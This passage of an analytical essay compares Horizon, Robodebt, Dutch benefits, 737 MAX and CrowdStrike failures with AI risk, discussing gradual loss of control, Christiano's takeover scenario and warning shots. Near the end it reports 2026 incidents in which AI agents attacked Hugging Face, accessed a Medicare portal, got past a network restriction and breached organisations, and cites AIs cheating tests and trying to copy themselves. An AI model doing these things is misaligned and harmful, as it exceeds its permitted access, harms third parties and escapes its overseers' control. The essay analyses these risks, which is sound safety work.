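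Recent theory is more reassuring about the total loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much worse a hiring market can do when each firm acts in its own interest than under the best overall arrangement. It finds that the loss is limited and concludes that monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare" in markets of the kind it models. The result does not cover other kinds of market. The total loss can also be small while every employer turns away the same one candidate in ten, because the jobs still go to people who can do them.

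The two theoretical papers model hiring, where no mistake can disable the market. Research on monoculture gives good reason to expect errors to concentrate on particular people, which would make the scandals worse for their victims. But the claim that humanity gets few chances requires a correlated failure in something everybody depends on at the same moment.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In the best-known recent example, on 19 July 2024, the American computer-security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines, hospitals and broadcasters were using them. The number of computers that crashed that day was about twenty times the number of Robodebt victims in more than four years.

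CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Optimists can reasonably argue from this that the model exaggerates the danger of reach, because a failure that hits more people at once is noticed sooner and is harder to deny, so it is corrected sooner. If a hundredfold increase in reach cut the correction time to a hundredth, the number of victims would stay the same.

The CrowdStrike outage was dealt with quickly for reasons besides its size. The crashed computers displayed an error screen, so anyone could see that something was wrong. The victims included large companies with lawyers and direct contacts at their supplier. The computers all failed within about an hour of each other, which pointed to a common cause. CrowdStrike could not plausibly have blamed its customers' dishonesty, as the Post Office blamed subpostmasters for the shortfalls in Horizon's accounts.

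Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people. The Federal Court of Australia described many of them as marginalised or vulnerable and poorly equipped to challenge a debt claimed by a government with far more money and information. Each person received a separate demand that might have been correct. Horizon's victims had even less chance to compare their experiences.

Withdrawing the update prevented further crashes, but many of the machines that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download the corrected version. Technicians had to go to them one at a time and delete a file by hand. Nearly all of the computers were back after about ten days. The fault had blocked the usual route for repairs, as had happened with the Viking 1 lander, but this time people could reach the machines in person.

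### Errors that look like ordinary decisions

A capable AI system could fail in either way, depending on its use. If it ran a payment network and stopped working, its users would notice within minutes. If it assessed benefit claims or loan applications, its mistakes would reach people one letter at a time, as Robodebt's did, and each letter would probably contain a plausible explanation.

People may not know that an algorithm played a part in a decision about them, and the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, points out that nobody can contest an automated decision without knowing this. The Home Office's tool for detecting possible sham marriages flags a disproportionate number of people from countries including Albania, Pakistan and Jamaica. The couples do not know why the tool flagged them.

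The organisation using a system may not know much about its faults either. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possible benefit fraud. It has admitted that its ability to check for bias is "limited" because it lacks data on claimants' protected characteristics, such as ethnicity. Its most senior official told MPs that he "really hopes" the department will not repeat the Post Office scandal.

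Errors can be harder to find in a more accurate system. Robodebt got about two-thirds of the cases in the class action wrong, so an auditor who checked 100 of them at random would have expected to find about 67 errors. A system that made 100 million decisions a year and got one in 1,000 wrong would harm 100,000 people a year. But an auditor who checked a random sample of 100 decisions would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one error.

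To have a 95% chance of finding one wrong decision, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 cases. If plausible explanations led the auditor to pass nine out of ten wrong decisions, that number would rise to about 30,000. Finding one mistake would still prove little, because every large organisation makes some, and managers could truthfully reply that the system was more accurate than the staff it had replaced.

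In the four scandals, people inside the organisations found the faults early, but the organisations spent years denying them. Highly accurate AI could make faults take longer both to find and to admit, because the organisation would receive fewer complaints and have a better reason to dismiss each one. Optimists can answer that when one system makes 100 million decisions, all the evidence is in one place. Anybody with access could search it for groups of people whom the system treated oddly, whereas a department with thousands of human decision-makers would have to investigate office by office.

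The outcome would depend on whether anyone had both access to the records and a reason to examine them. The Post Office had the records but mostly lacked a reason to look, and outsiders who had one spent years trying to get access.

Fast detection helps only when harm builds up over time. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within 78 minutes, but by then 8.5 million computers had crashed. They could be restored because the crashes did no permanent damage. If software with the same reach had set drug doses in hospitals and got them all wrong in the same hour, staff might have noticed just as quickly but still been too late to save many of their patients.

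## When a slow failure becomes permanent

A fault that gave thousands of hospital patients the wrong dose would do irreversible harm within an hour, but the country could still replace the software. For a loss to be irrecoverable, people would have to permanently lose the ability to change course. If the software is not trying to cause that, something else has to cause it.

A slow failure could become permanent in four ways. People might have given up the old way of working and be unable to do without the system. The courts and regulators that ought to correct the system might depend on it themselves. The system might produce the only evidence of its own faults. Or the people who gain from it might be powerful enough to block any change. All four happened to some extent in the scandals, but each time something kept the loss from becoming permanent.

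Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who calls a loss permanent must explain why people could never reverse it, even if the harm is severe or long-lasting. Horizon shows why this standard is reasonable. In 2018, after about eighteen years of false shortfalls, a sub-postmaster could sensibly have concluded that the errors would never be corrected, but the High Court ruled against the Post Office the next year.

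### Losing the old way of working

People often answer fears about AI by saying that someone can switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that this often works, but only if people notice the danger in time, can reach all the parts that matter, and can stop them without causing something worse.

Horizon has never met the last condition. The Post Office cannot run its branches without an accounting system, and they still use Horizon. The Post Office could end most of the harm anyway, because the harm came from what managers did with the figures, and branches could record sales on Horizon without the Post Office prosecuting anyone.

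The other organisations could more easily do without their systems. The Australian department had checked incomes by hand before Robodebt and could stop raising averaged debts without a replacement. The Dutch tax authority could pay childcare benefits without its risk model, and airlines had other aircraft.

A more capable system could take over so much work that nobody is left who knows how to do it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this loss of skill to start early, because firms and workers have little reason to invest in skills they think machines will soon take over. Slow correction of one failure therefore makes the next harder to correct, because fewer people still know how to do the work without the system. If a tenth of them leave each year and nobody trains successors, 63% are left after four years and four months, which is how long Robodebt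 lasted, and only 25% after thirteen years.

But people can relearn a skill. If that took three years, a country that could do without the system for that long would suffer no permanent loss. A country could not go three weeks without a system that distributed its food, so it would have to build the replacement while the old system was still running. Organisations often replace important software this way. It is slow and expensive, as the Post Office has found, but it becomes impossible only if somebody or something stops them.

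### When the correctors depend on the system

No court or regulator in the four scandals needed the faulty system for its own work, though several relied on what the system's owners told them. A regulator that used the system it oversees would be more dependent on it. A regulator whose staff ask an AI model to sort complaints may never see complaints about that model, even if the model's maker is honest.

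Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards which look separate can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure or information, so the number of safeguards is a poor measure of protection. Five independent bodies that each had a 30% chance of catching a fault would all miss it about 17% of the time. If all five relied on one AI tool with a 30% chance of recognising the fault, they would all miss it 70% of the time, and five more bodies using the same tool would make no difference. One extra body using an independent method, with the same 30% chance, would lower the figure to 49%.

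China grounded the 737 MAX before the American regulator did, so a foreign regulator acted as a check on the American one. Foreign regulators would be a much weaker check if most countries' regulators used the same few AI models.

Courts could come to depend on AI more subtly. Kulveit and colleagues note that lawyers already use it to draft contracts and analyse documents, and think it could later draft legislation and decide cases. The law might then grow too complex for people to follow without AI. A judge could still rule against an AI system, but might need another copy of the same system to explain the statute.

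Even so, judges can put a tool aside once they have reason to distrust it. That reason would have to come from outside the tool, most obviously from the victims, since a wrongly accused sub-postmaster knows she did not take the money. This kind of dependence would become permanent only if victims could no longer reach anyone willing to investigate without relying on the system.

### When the system supplies the evidence

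This went furthest in the Horizon trials. In the 1980s, prosecutors in England and Wales had to prove that a computer was working properly before they could use its output as evidence. In 1999, the year the Post Office began installing Horizon, Parliament dropped the requirement because computers had become more reliable.

From then on, the courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly, and anyone who disagreed had to produce some evidence of a fault, such as the code or a log of what the user had typed. This presumption is convenient for a familiar device with a simple job, but it harmed trials that involved a national accounting network.

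A shortfall was the difference between the cash and stock that the sub-postmaster counted in the branch and the amount that Horizon calculated should be there. Anyone could check the count, but the evidence that money was missing also depended on Horizon's calculation, which the court took as correct until the defendant showed otherwise. To do that, defendants needed Fujitsu's error records, and most had no way of knowing which ones to ask the Post Office for. The few who found an expert tended to get a settlement and a confidentiality agreement, so later defendants could not use what the expert had found.

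In a hypothetical company with 10,000 branches, the managers of ten branches steal in one year, and software errors create equally large shortfalls in 50 others. The accounts of all 60 look the same. A court that presumes the software is right has no reason to acquit anyone, so it convicts 50 innocent people along with ten thieves. The company may well take the 60 convictions as proof that theft is common and that its software is good at catching it. Convictions based on Horizon's output could in this way become evidence that Horizon was accurate.

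The circular reasoning in the Horizon case failed because Fujitsu's engineers had kept notes of the bugs they found. The other cases also had evidence from outside the software. Robodebt recipients could sometimes find old payslips, and satellites had tracked both of the 737 MAX aircraft that crashed.

A company could now have an AI system keep the accounts, log its own errors, answer complaints and summarise all of it for the auditor, so no engineer would be keeping notes. A sub-postmaster could still count the cash in the drawer, and a false debt would still conflict with somebody's bank statement. Such evidence is hard to remove completely where the system's output concerns money or aircraft. It may not exist at all where the system advises a minister on policy or ranks grant applicants, because nobody can check the output against a known right answer.

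### When those who gain can block change

The Post Office, which had money, lawyers and the government as its owner, delayed correction for most of two decades. Dutch ministers kept documents from parliament, and Australian officials misled the Ombudsman. But all of them still needed other people's consent, because ministers need votes and departments need budgets. When the British government promised a law days after the television drama about Horizon, it had to face an election within about a year.

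Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need for consent is the main reason institutions serve ordinary people, and that AI could remove it. Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Companies depend on them as workers and customers. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. So institutions have to keep people reasonably content even when nobody votes or protests. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future in which AI has removed this need to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' taxes less and tend to listen to them less. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies, and whose police and army were largely automated, could ignore the kind of public anger that followed the television drama about Horizon.

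A failure is also harder to correct when more people gain from the system. Horizon's defenders were one organisation, its supplier and some managers with reputations to protect. If an AI system generated a large share of a country's income, its defenders would include the finance ministry, the pension funds and many voters, most of them acting honestly.

| Route | How far it went in the scandals | What stopped it | What would make it permanent |
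|---|---|---|---|
| The old way of working is gone | The Post Office still cannot do without Horizon | It could end prosecutions and keep the software | Nobody can build a replacement while the system runs |
| Correctors depend on the system | Criminal courts relied on Horizon's figures | The High Court and foreign regulators had other information | Everyone able to act relies on the same system |
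| The system supplies the evidence | Horizon's figures were the evidence that money was missing | Engineers' notes, payslips and satellite data | The fault leaves no trace elsewhere |
| Those who gain block change | Officials and managers delayed correction for years | They needed courts, voters and public money | They no longer need anyone's consent |

Only the power to block change could by itself make a loss permanent. A society that lacks evidence, independent judges or the old skills can acquire them again if nobody prevents it. Lacking them is dangerous mainly because it delays correction, and the system's defenders may become too strong to overrule in the meantime. The case for a permanent failure without an adversary therefore depends on whether anyone, or anything, could gain that much power without a takeover.

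### How control could slip away gradually

Paul Christiano, who expects people to learn a good deal about alignment from weaker systems, gave an early account of such a loss in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try messages until it finds one that gets Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob can't learn by trial and error whether he should. A police force can lower its figure for reported crime either by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. Christiano expects AI to make organisations much better at hitting such targets, and so to widen the gap between the targets and what people want.

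Robodebt was a crude version of this, since its total of debts looked like success until somebody asked whether people owed the money. Christiano expects people to catch many such failures at first and choose better measures. Later in his scenario, the repairs become too complicated for people to work out, so AI systems design them too, by trial and error against some other target. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Meanwhile, most people are getting richer, so well-informed observers can honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a time when everyone agrees that something is.

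In the second half of the essay, Christiano adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves, so there is an adversary again. One of his examples hardly needs an adversary, though. As armies and government offices become automated, leaders depend on machinery they do not understand. Then a general gives an order and nothing happens. The general tries to fix the problem through the same machinery, and that fails too.

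A gradual failure may still leave little time. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano wrote that the period in which people could still have acted might look brief to an onlooker, with an open takeover perhaps a year or so after things went wrong. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within a year of the first harm, but the other three corrections took much longer. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI risk, then argued that the in-between state would be unstable. People would either still have reasonably trustworthy AI and use it to undo the damage, or have lost the power to undo it and soon lose everything else. Christiano's median forecast, though, was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

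The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which one event ends everything, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms wear down a society's ability to recover until a shock it would once have survived brings it down. Her example is an imagined 2040 in which fake media have ruined public debate, hackers get in through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage.

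Her account allows for partial recoveries, so a record of corrected scandals does not refute it. The long-term effect depends on whether each recovery is complete. If every failure lowers a society's resilience by ten points and correction restores nine, fifty failures lower it by fifty points, even though each was corrected. If people come out of a scandal with stronger courts and more suspicion of software, resilience rises instead. Nobody has measured the net effect of the four scandals on resilience.

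The last step, from collapse to collapse without recovery, is weaker. Grey and Segerie, citing earlier work, say it is possible but extremely unlikely that no civilisation would ever rebuild after a collapse. Permanent loss of control seems more plausible, because a surviving system could keep preventing people from rebuilding what they had lost.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow failure that becomes permanent. In their account, no AI needs to plot anything, and each may do exactly what its operators ask. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that do not, and countries face similar pressure from rivals. As people earn less and matter less to production, they lose influence over companies, which use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Obvious remedies can make things worse. If a government taxes AI profits to give everyone an income, people keep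 their standard of living but come to rely on a state that no longer depends on them.

A risk estimate that counts only disasters would leave this out. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore split the total into two parts:

chance of a permanent loss = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that people do not fully recover from it) + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

With invented figures, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of full recovery leave a 0.5% risk of a catastrophe without full recovery. If there is also a 2% chance that people lose control gradually, the total risk is 2.5%, and four-fifths of it involves no disaster. The formula only combines the probabilities put into it, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no figures. But it shows that a good record of recovering from disasters is little evidence about the risk of losing control gradually.

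### Whether people would notice and resist

The simplest objection is that people keep legal authority however much work AI does, since parliaments can still pass laws and companies can still cancel contracts. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that delegation alone proves nothing, and that people often hand over decisions while keeping the right to take them back. But they ask whether people could use that right. An organisation may be free to switch a system off but have nobody who could do its work the next day. The Post Office has had the legal power to abandon Horizon since 1999. Organisations can keep decisions reversible by retaining trained staff, running independent backups and practising the changeover, so dependence is partly their choice.

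Institutions can check one another, as when courts restrain governments and governments regulate firms. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also run the other way, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. They also think the same incentives to rely on AI would act on every institution at about the same time, leaving few able to correct the rest.

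The effect of competition between countries is harder to judge. It helped with the 737 MAX, because China could ground an American aircraft without much harm to itself. Christiano expects the opposite for AI, since a country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. Shulman could imagine a mixed result, in which countries taken over by AI systems coexist with countries that keep control of their AI. That outcome would be terrible but not an irrecoverable loss for humanity, because people in the second group would still have a future.

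Others object that a slow loss gives people time to act. Jedlička (2026) makes this objection to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the loss, such as protest, political conflict and changes of mind. People respond to what they believe is coming. Customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money, which can cause a sound bank to fail. Fear of AI could likewise lead to laws, strikes or a political movement long before any machine had the power people feared.

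Jedlička is right that a society which never fights back is unrealistic. In these scandals, campaigners, lawyers and a few stubborn MPs pushed for the corrections. But the sub-postmasters' campaign took ten years to win its judgment, and it won in a court that the Post Office could not control. We should therefore expect resistance to lead to correction only while some institution is free to respond to it. Jedlička does not claim that resistance will make everything safe, and he thinks the conflict over AI might itself cause the worst disruption.

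Those who expect a gradual loss can reply that AI would make resistance harder to organise. Kulveit and colleagues think that an AI-equipped state might predict protests and break them up before they grew, and that AI could find and exploit people's psychological weaknesses more efficiently than earlier technology. Christiano thinks that popular reform movements would probably arise but mostly push in the wrong direction, because few people would understand what had gone wrong. The scandals don't test these political forecasts, because no official in London or Canberra had such tools.

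### Which steps anyone has measured

The gradual argument starts from data. Economists have long measured how much of national income goes to workers and how much of spending comes from consumers, and historians and political scientists have studied how states behave when they need their citizens less. Its middle steps are partly observable, since organisations delegate decisions to AI. The British welfare and immigration departments, for example, already use machine learning to choose whom to investigate.

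The last steps from a slow failure to a permanent one rest on argument. Kasirzadeh offers a thought experiment, and Christiano tells a story that he expects to be wrong in its details. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human influence as a number between 0 and 1 but say that nobody has calibrated the scale. None of them shows that any country has lost the ability to stop using an AI system in its public decisions.

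Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would help, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and the share of widely read or watched material that people still create. They report no results, and such figures would measure use more directly than dependence. A benefits office might let AI make 90% of its decisions and still be able to return to manual work within a week because it had kept its trained staff. Another might use AI for 5% of its decisions and have nobody left who understood the rules for those cases. To judge how close a failure is to becoming permanent, people would need to know how long each office could keep working with the system switched off, and whether anyone outside the office could order the shutdown.

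## Whether institutions learn from failures they survive

People who doubt that humanity gets few chances with advanced AI expect the failures it survives to teach it how to get the critical attempt right. That takes more than repairing the system that failed, because the next dangerous system will be different. Boeing repaired MCAS by making it compare two sensors. To learn from the failure, Boeing and its regulator would also have to become warier of the next program that could move an aircraft's tail without a pilot's command.

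Christiano expects people to discover a lot from weaker AI, and worries more that companies will not act on what they learn. The scandals can be used to test that worry. All four reached their turning point in 2019, so the institutions have had about seven years to change. Something similar has since gone wrong in each field. How people handled these later failures is better evidence of learning than a list of reforms, though the later cases are as hand-picked as the first four.

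### What Britain has done since Horizon

In July 2025 Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of his final report, which covers redress and Horizon's effects on people. Since March 2026 the government has tracked the report's recommendations on a public dashboard, the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), last updated on 13 October 2026. The dashboard's user guide lists 19 recommendations, all from the first volume. The dashboard records whether the government accepted each one and whether the work is in progress or complete.

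Recommendations can be completed without changing how an institution behaves. The first of the 19 recommendations asked the government to reply in writing by 10 October 2025. In its *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade accepted this and said that publishing the response fulfilled it. The second asked ministers to explain publicly what they meant by "full and fair" redress. These are reasonable requests, but all 19 could be completed and the Post Office might still treat the next sub-postmaster who complained about its software as a thief.

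Lessons of that sort should come in the remaining five volumes, which follow Horizon from its origins to the present. Williams had expected to finish them in about a year. In his *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), dated 8 July, he called that too optimistic and said he was "still some months away". He had sent warning letters to the people he criticises in the second and third volumes, as the law requires, and he must consider their replies before he publishes. He also decided not to release the volumes one at a time, because most make sense only when read together.

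The inquiry's final report has been delayed in stages. Williams at first hoped to publish everything in December 2025, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, an LBC report that was current at the end of November 2026, describes the final report as still to come, almost two years after the hearings ended. Williams has good reason to take care, since the scandal began with people in authority accusing others on poor evidence. But AI developers released several generations of models in the same period, and an inquiry into one of those models at this pace would report on a system that nobody used any more.

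Criminal charges are further off. The police have interviewed 12 of their 15 main suspects, according to Rowe, and hope to have files ready for prosecutors in late 2027 or early 2028. They had said they would need 210 investigators to meet that schedule, but they have 135. The prospect of punishment may make managers more honest about faulty software, but British managers have not faced much of that prospect yet. The Post Office has at least named the suppliers that will replace Fujitsu, which counts as repair.

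### The presumption that computers are right

The clearest test of whether Britain has learned from Horizon is the courts' presumption that a computer was working properly, because it will apply to whatever software prosecutors rely on next. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* traces the presumption to 1997 advice from the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms. The barrister Paul Marshall argues that the advice rested on the mistaken beliefs that most computer errors are obvious to the user and that the user causes most of them. The Post Office had told the Law Commission that it wanted the previous rule abolished. It then used the presumption to prosecute people over errors that users could not see.

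The scandal directly disproved the reasoning behind the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing it, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In early September 2026 the government's website still listed the call for evidence as closed, the label it uses until ministers publish an outcome, and the government that launched it had left office.

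Members of the House of Lords tried to use a bill on victims and courts to set conditions for using computer evidence in criminal trials. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by a legal reform charity, supported their amendment. So did Lord Beamish, who as the MP Kevan Jones had helped to expose Capture. He told the Lords in March 2026 that ministers had treated the question as "too hard to deal with", although other countries had already moved ahead, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In another speech on the amendment, a peer complained that a year had passed without a change he considered simple and uncontroversial, and warned that courts would go on convicting people in the meantime. A minister, Lord Stockwood, said that work was under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at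 change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

Computer Weekly credits the ITV drama with prompting the law that quashed the convictions and with making reform of the rule more urgent. Parliament passed the law in under five months, but reform of the rule has understandably been slower. Quashing the convictions affected a known group of people whom the public pitied, and it didn't make future prosecutions harder. A new evidence rule would affect every trial that uses phone records or a breath test, and a badly drafted one could let guilty people go free or overload the courts. Practice may have changed more than the law, since defence lawyers now know about Horizon and judges may be more willing to listen to them, but nobody seems to have measured this.

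One later case suggests that habits have not changed much. In August 2025 the press revealed a bug in software used by the courts service that could make evidence disappear, or seem to disappear, from case files. Solicitors Journal calls the service's handling of the bug a cover-up. The service said it had found no sign that the bug had changed the outcome of any case. That may be true, but the Post Office used to give much the same assurance. The courts service also runs the courts where anyone would have to challenge its claim.

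### Later failures in Australia, the Netherlands and aviation

Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt made 57 recommendations in July 2023. That November, the government accepted all but one of them, in full or in principle. The exception was a recommendation to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet papers. The Cabinet papers on Robodebt had left out the scheme's legal problem. The commission also wanted a single legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Sixteen months after it reported, the Attorney-General's Department was asking the public how such a framework should work.

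Holding individuals to account took longer still. The Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate them. The anti-corruption commission reversed that decision in early 2025, after its own inspector found fault with how the commissioner had handled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it reported findings against two officials, more than eleven years after the advice that averaging was unlawful. The process was slow, but the findings did come from an outside body whose own mistake had been corrected.

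The next case overlapped with the commission's inquiry into Robodebt. From April 2022 the law required officials to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling their payments for missed obligations, but the automated system kept cancelling payments without this step until July 2024. The Ombudsman, which had wrongly cleared Robodebt in 2017, reported in August 2025 that the system had unlawfully cut off 964 people. The harm lasted about two years and three months, roughly half as long as Robodebt, and reached far fewer people. But a department had again automated a decision without checking that the software followed the law.

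The Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, and the data protection authority has coordinated their supervision since 2023. Ministers also promised to replace the childcare benefit with direct payments to nurseries, which would remove the need to reclaim money from parents. They first aimed for 2025 but have since delayed the change by several years.

Meanwhile, the agency that pays Dutch student grants had been using its own risk model since 2012. Students who live away from home get a larger grant, and the model picked out those who might be lying about it, based on their age, their type of course and how near they lived to their parents. It did not use nationality, the factor that had made the tax authority's model notorious, but it still led the agency to inspect students from migrant families disproportionately. Journalists exposed this in June 2023,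 about two and a half years after the cabinet resigned over the benefits affair.

The response was very different from the tax authority's. The minister halted the model within days, the government apologised in March 2024, and that November it set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. Dutch institutions had evidently learned to admit mistakes but not to look for them, even though every agency that scored people for fraud risk had reason to check its model after 2021.

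Aviation has the best record of the four. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) more about safety-critical systems. It also protected company engineers who certify aircraft for the FAA from pressure by their managers. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing's workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and then limited how many 737s Boeing could build, which hurt the company far more than a fine would have.

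The regulator acted much faster than the 135 days it took in 2018 and 2019, and this time it did not wait for a second accident. Even so, the accident investigators blamed Boeing's poor training and oversight of its factory workers, and criticised the FAA for failing to deal with repeated faults in the company's record-keeping. The lesson about certification had also begun to fade. The 2020 law required new airliners certified after a two-year deadline to have a modern system of cockpit alerts. When two new versions of the MAX were about to miss that deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other improvements.

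In all of these cases, people stopped the later failure sooner than the earlier one, or at least sooner once outsiders knew about it, but none of the reforms prevented it. That is a respectable result for limiting the damage from ordinary software. It is much less comforting for a critical try with advanced AI, where even a fast response to a new kind of failure comes too late by definition.

### Whether a warning shot would help

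A warning shot is a serious but survivable failure that could prompt people to prevent a worse one. The first 737 MAX crash could have served as a warning shot. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have high hopes for warning shots, expecting a frightening but limited disaster to make governments act when arguments have not.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, advise against counting on institutions to learn from AI disasters they survive in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to stop it. Any disaster that people survive will therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and people may draw the wrong conclusion from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies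 might reply that they urgently needed to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

The Dutch parliament misread a failure when it answered a Bulgarian gang's fraud with a tougher law. Because MPs already believed that fraud was the problem, their quick response made officials harsher towards honest parents.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to the warnings. AI systems have already cheated on tests and tried to copy themselves in laboratory experiments, and people have excused each report by saying, for example, that the setting was artificial or that the attempt seldom succeeded. A slightly worse incident a year later then seems like old news. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet, so visible harm need not grow in proportion to the risk.

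Their example of a wasted warning is COVID-19. Experts had worried for years about research that makes viruses more dangerous, and scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Even a small chance that it did would seem to justify banning the riskiest experiments, which few scientists carry out and which have produced little of value. In August 2025, when the supplement appeared, this research was still going on in most of the world. Some virologists would dispute that it has produced little of value, but the comparison holds as long as the expected harm exceeds the benefit.

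Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI developers cannot trace failures to their causes as NASA could, because they train their systems without designing the inner workings. When fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts on the launchpad in 1967, NASA's engineers knew every part of the spacecraft. They could trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the next seven crews that set out to land on the Moon did so. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, AI developers respond to a misbehaving model by training it further until it misbehaves less often. They compare the companies to alchemists who saw colleagues go mad and could not tell that the poison was mercury.

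The scandals provide the least evidence on this argument, because all four systems were simple enough for an expert to explain. The cause of each failure was clear once somebody had access to the records, yet institutions still took years to act on it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about AI, its developers would face the same delay and would also not know what caused a failure.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, also argues against relying on warning shots, though she doesn't conclude that they are useless. Nor do Yudkowsky and Soares, who think they could help if people prepare first. They give the example of the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government, and the attacks gave them an opening. In the same way, politicians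 who already understood the danger of superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster to win a ban on building it.

People who are more hopeful about learning can accept the point about preparation and propose a different response. Carlsmith thinks that people might catch an AI trying to take over and study it. Somebody would need to have kept records of what the AI did, and the company would have to give them to people able to interpret them. Aviation made such preparations long ago, by putting flight recorders on airliners and giving investigators a legal right to the wreckage. British ministers were able to respond so quickly to the television drama partly because a High Court judgment had already set out Horizon's faults and a set of appeals had succeeded. The drama added public anger to facts that were no longer in dispute.

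Preparation was not enough to change the evidence rule, however. Campaigners had a case, a history and a draft amendment, but they lacked a minister for whom doing nothing would be more trouble than acting. A warning shot puts ministers in that position for only a few months.

### The AI incidents of 2026

AI developers have now had survivable failures of their own, involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out a chain of actions to complete a task. Unlike Horizon, agents can work around a restriction that blocks their task. This makes them an imperfect match for the scandals, but closer to the systems that Yudkowsky fears.

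The best documented of these failures began when agents OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Path to Astra* (both 2026). The late September dates come from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (both 2026).

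| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts that run |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release a new model, GPT-6 Astra |
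| 20 September | An agent in a training run gets past a network restriction, and OpenAI stops the run |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

A separate incident took longer to surface. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. In between, it started its largest training run and began to release GPT-6 Astra. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), links the second pause to incidents of this kind over the summer, but OpenAI's report gives the event of 20 September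 as the trigger.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, found out late. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

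### Whether the developers corrected faster, and for how long

The response to the Hugging Face attack suggests that institutions do learn from failures they survive. OpenAI identified its agents and moved to contain them nine days after the attack began. The equivalent response took 135 days for the 737 MAX and thirteen years for the Horizon prosecutions. On 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, OpenAI published its own account, together with independent reports by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. Nobody outside the Post Office and Fujitsu had comparable findings on Horizon for most of two decades.

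Those reports are also partial evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who had written a year earlier that the usual reaction to alarming behaviour was a shrug. In this case a developer stopped work on its most valuable product. But the METR report examines how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated, and an engineer could not use it to work out which part of the model to change.
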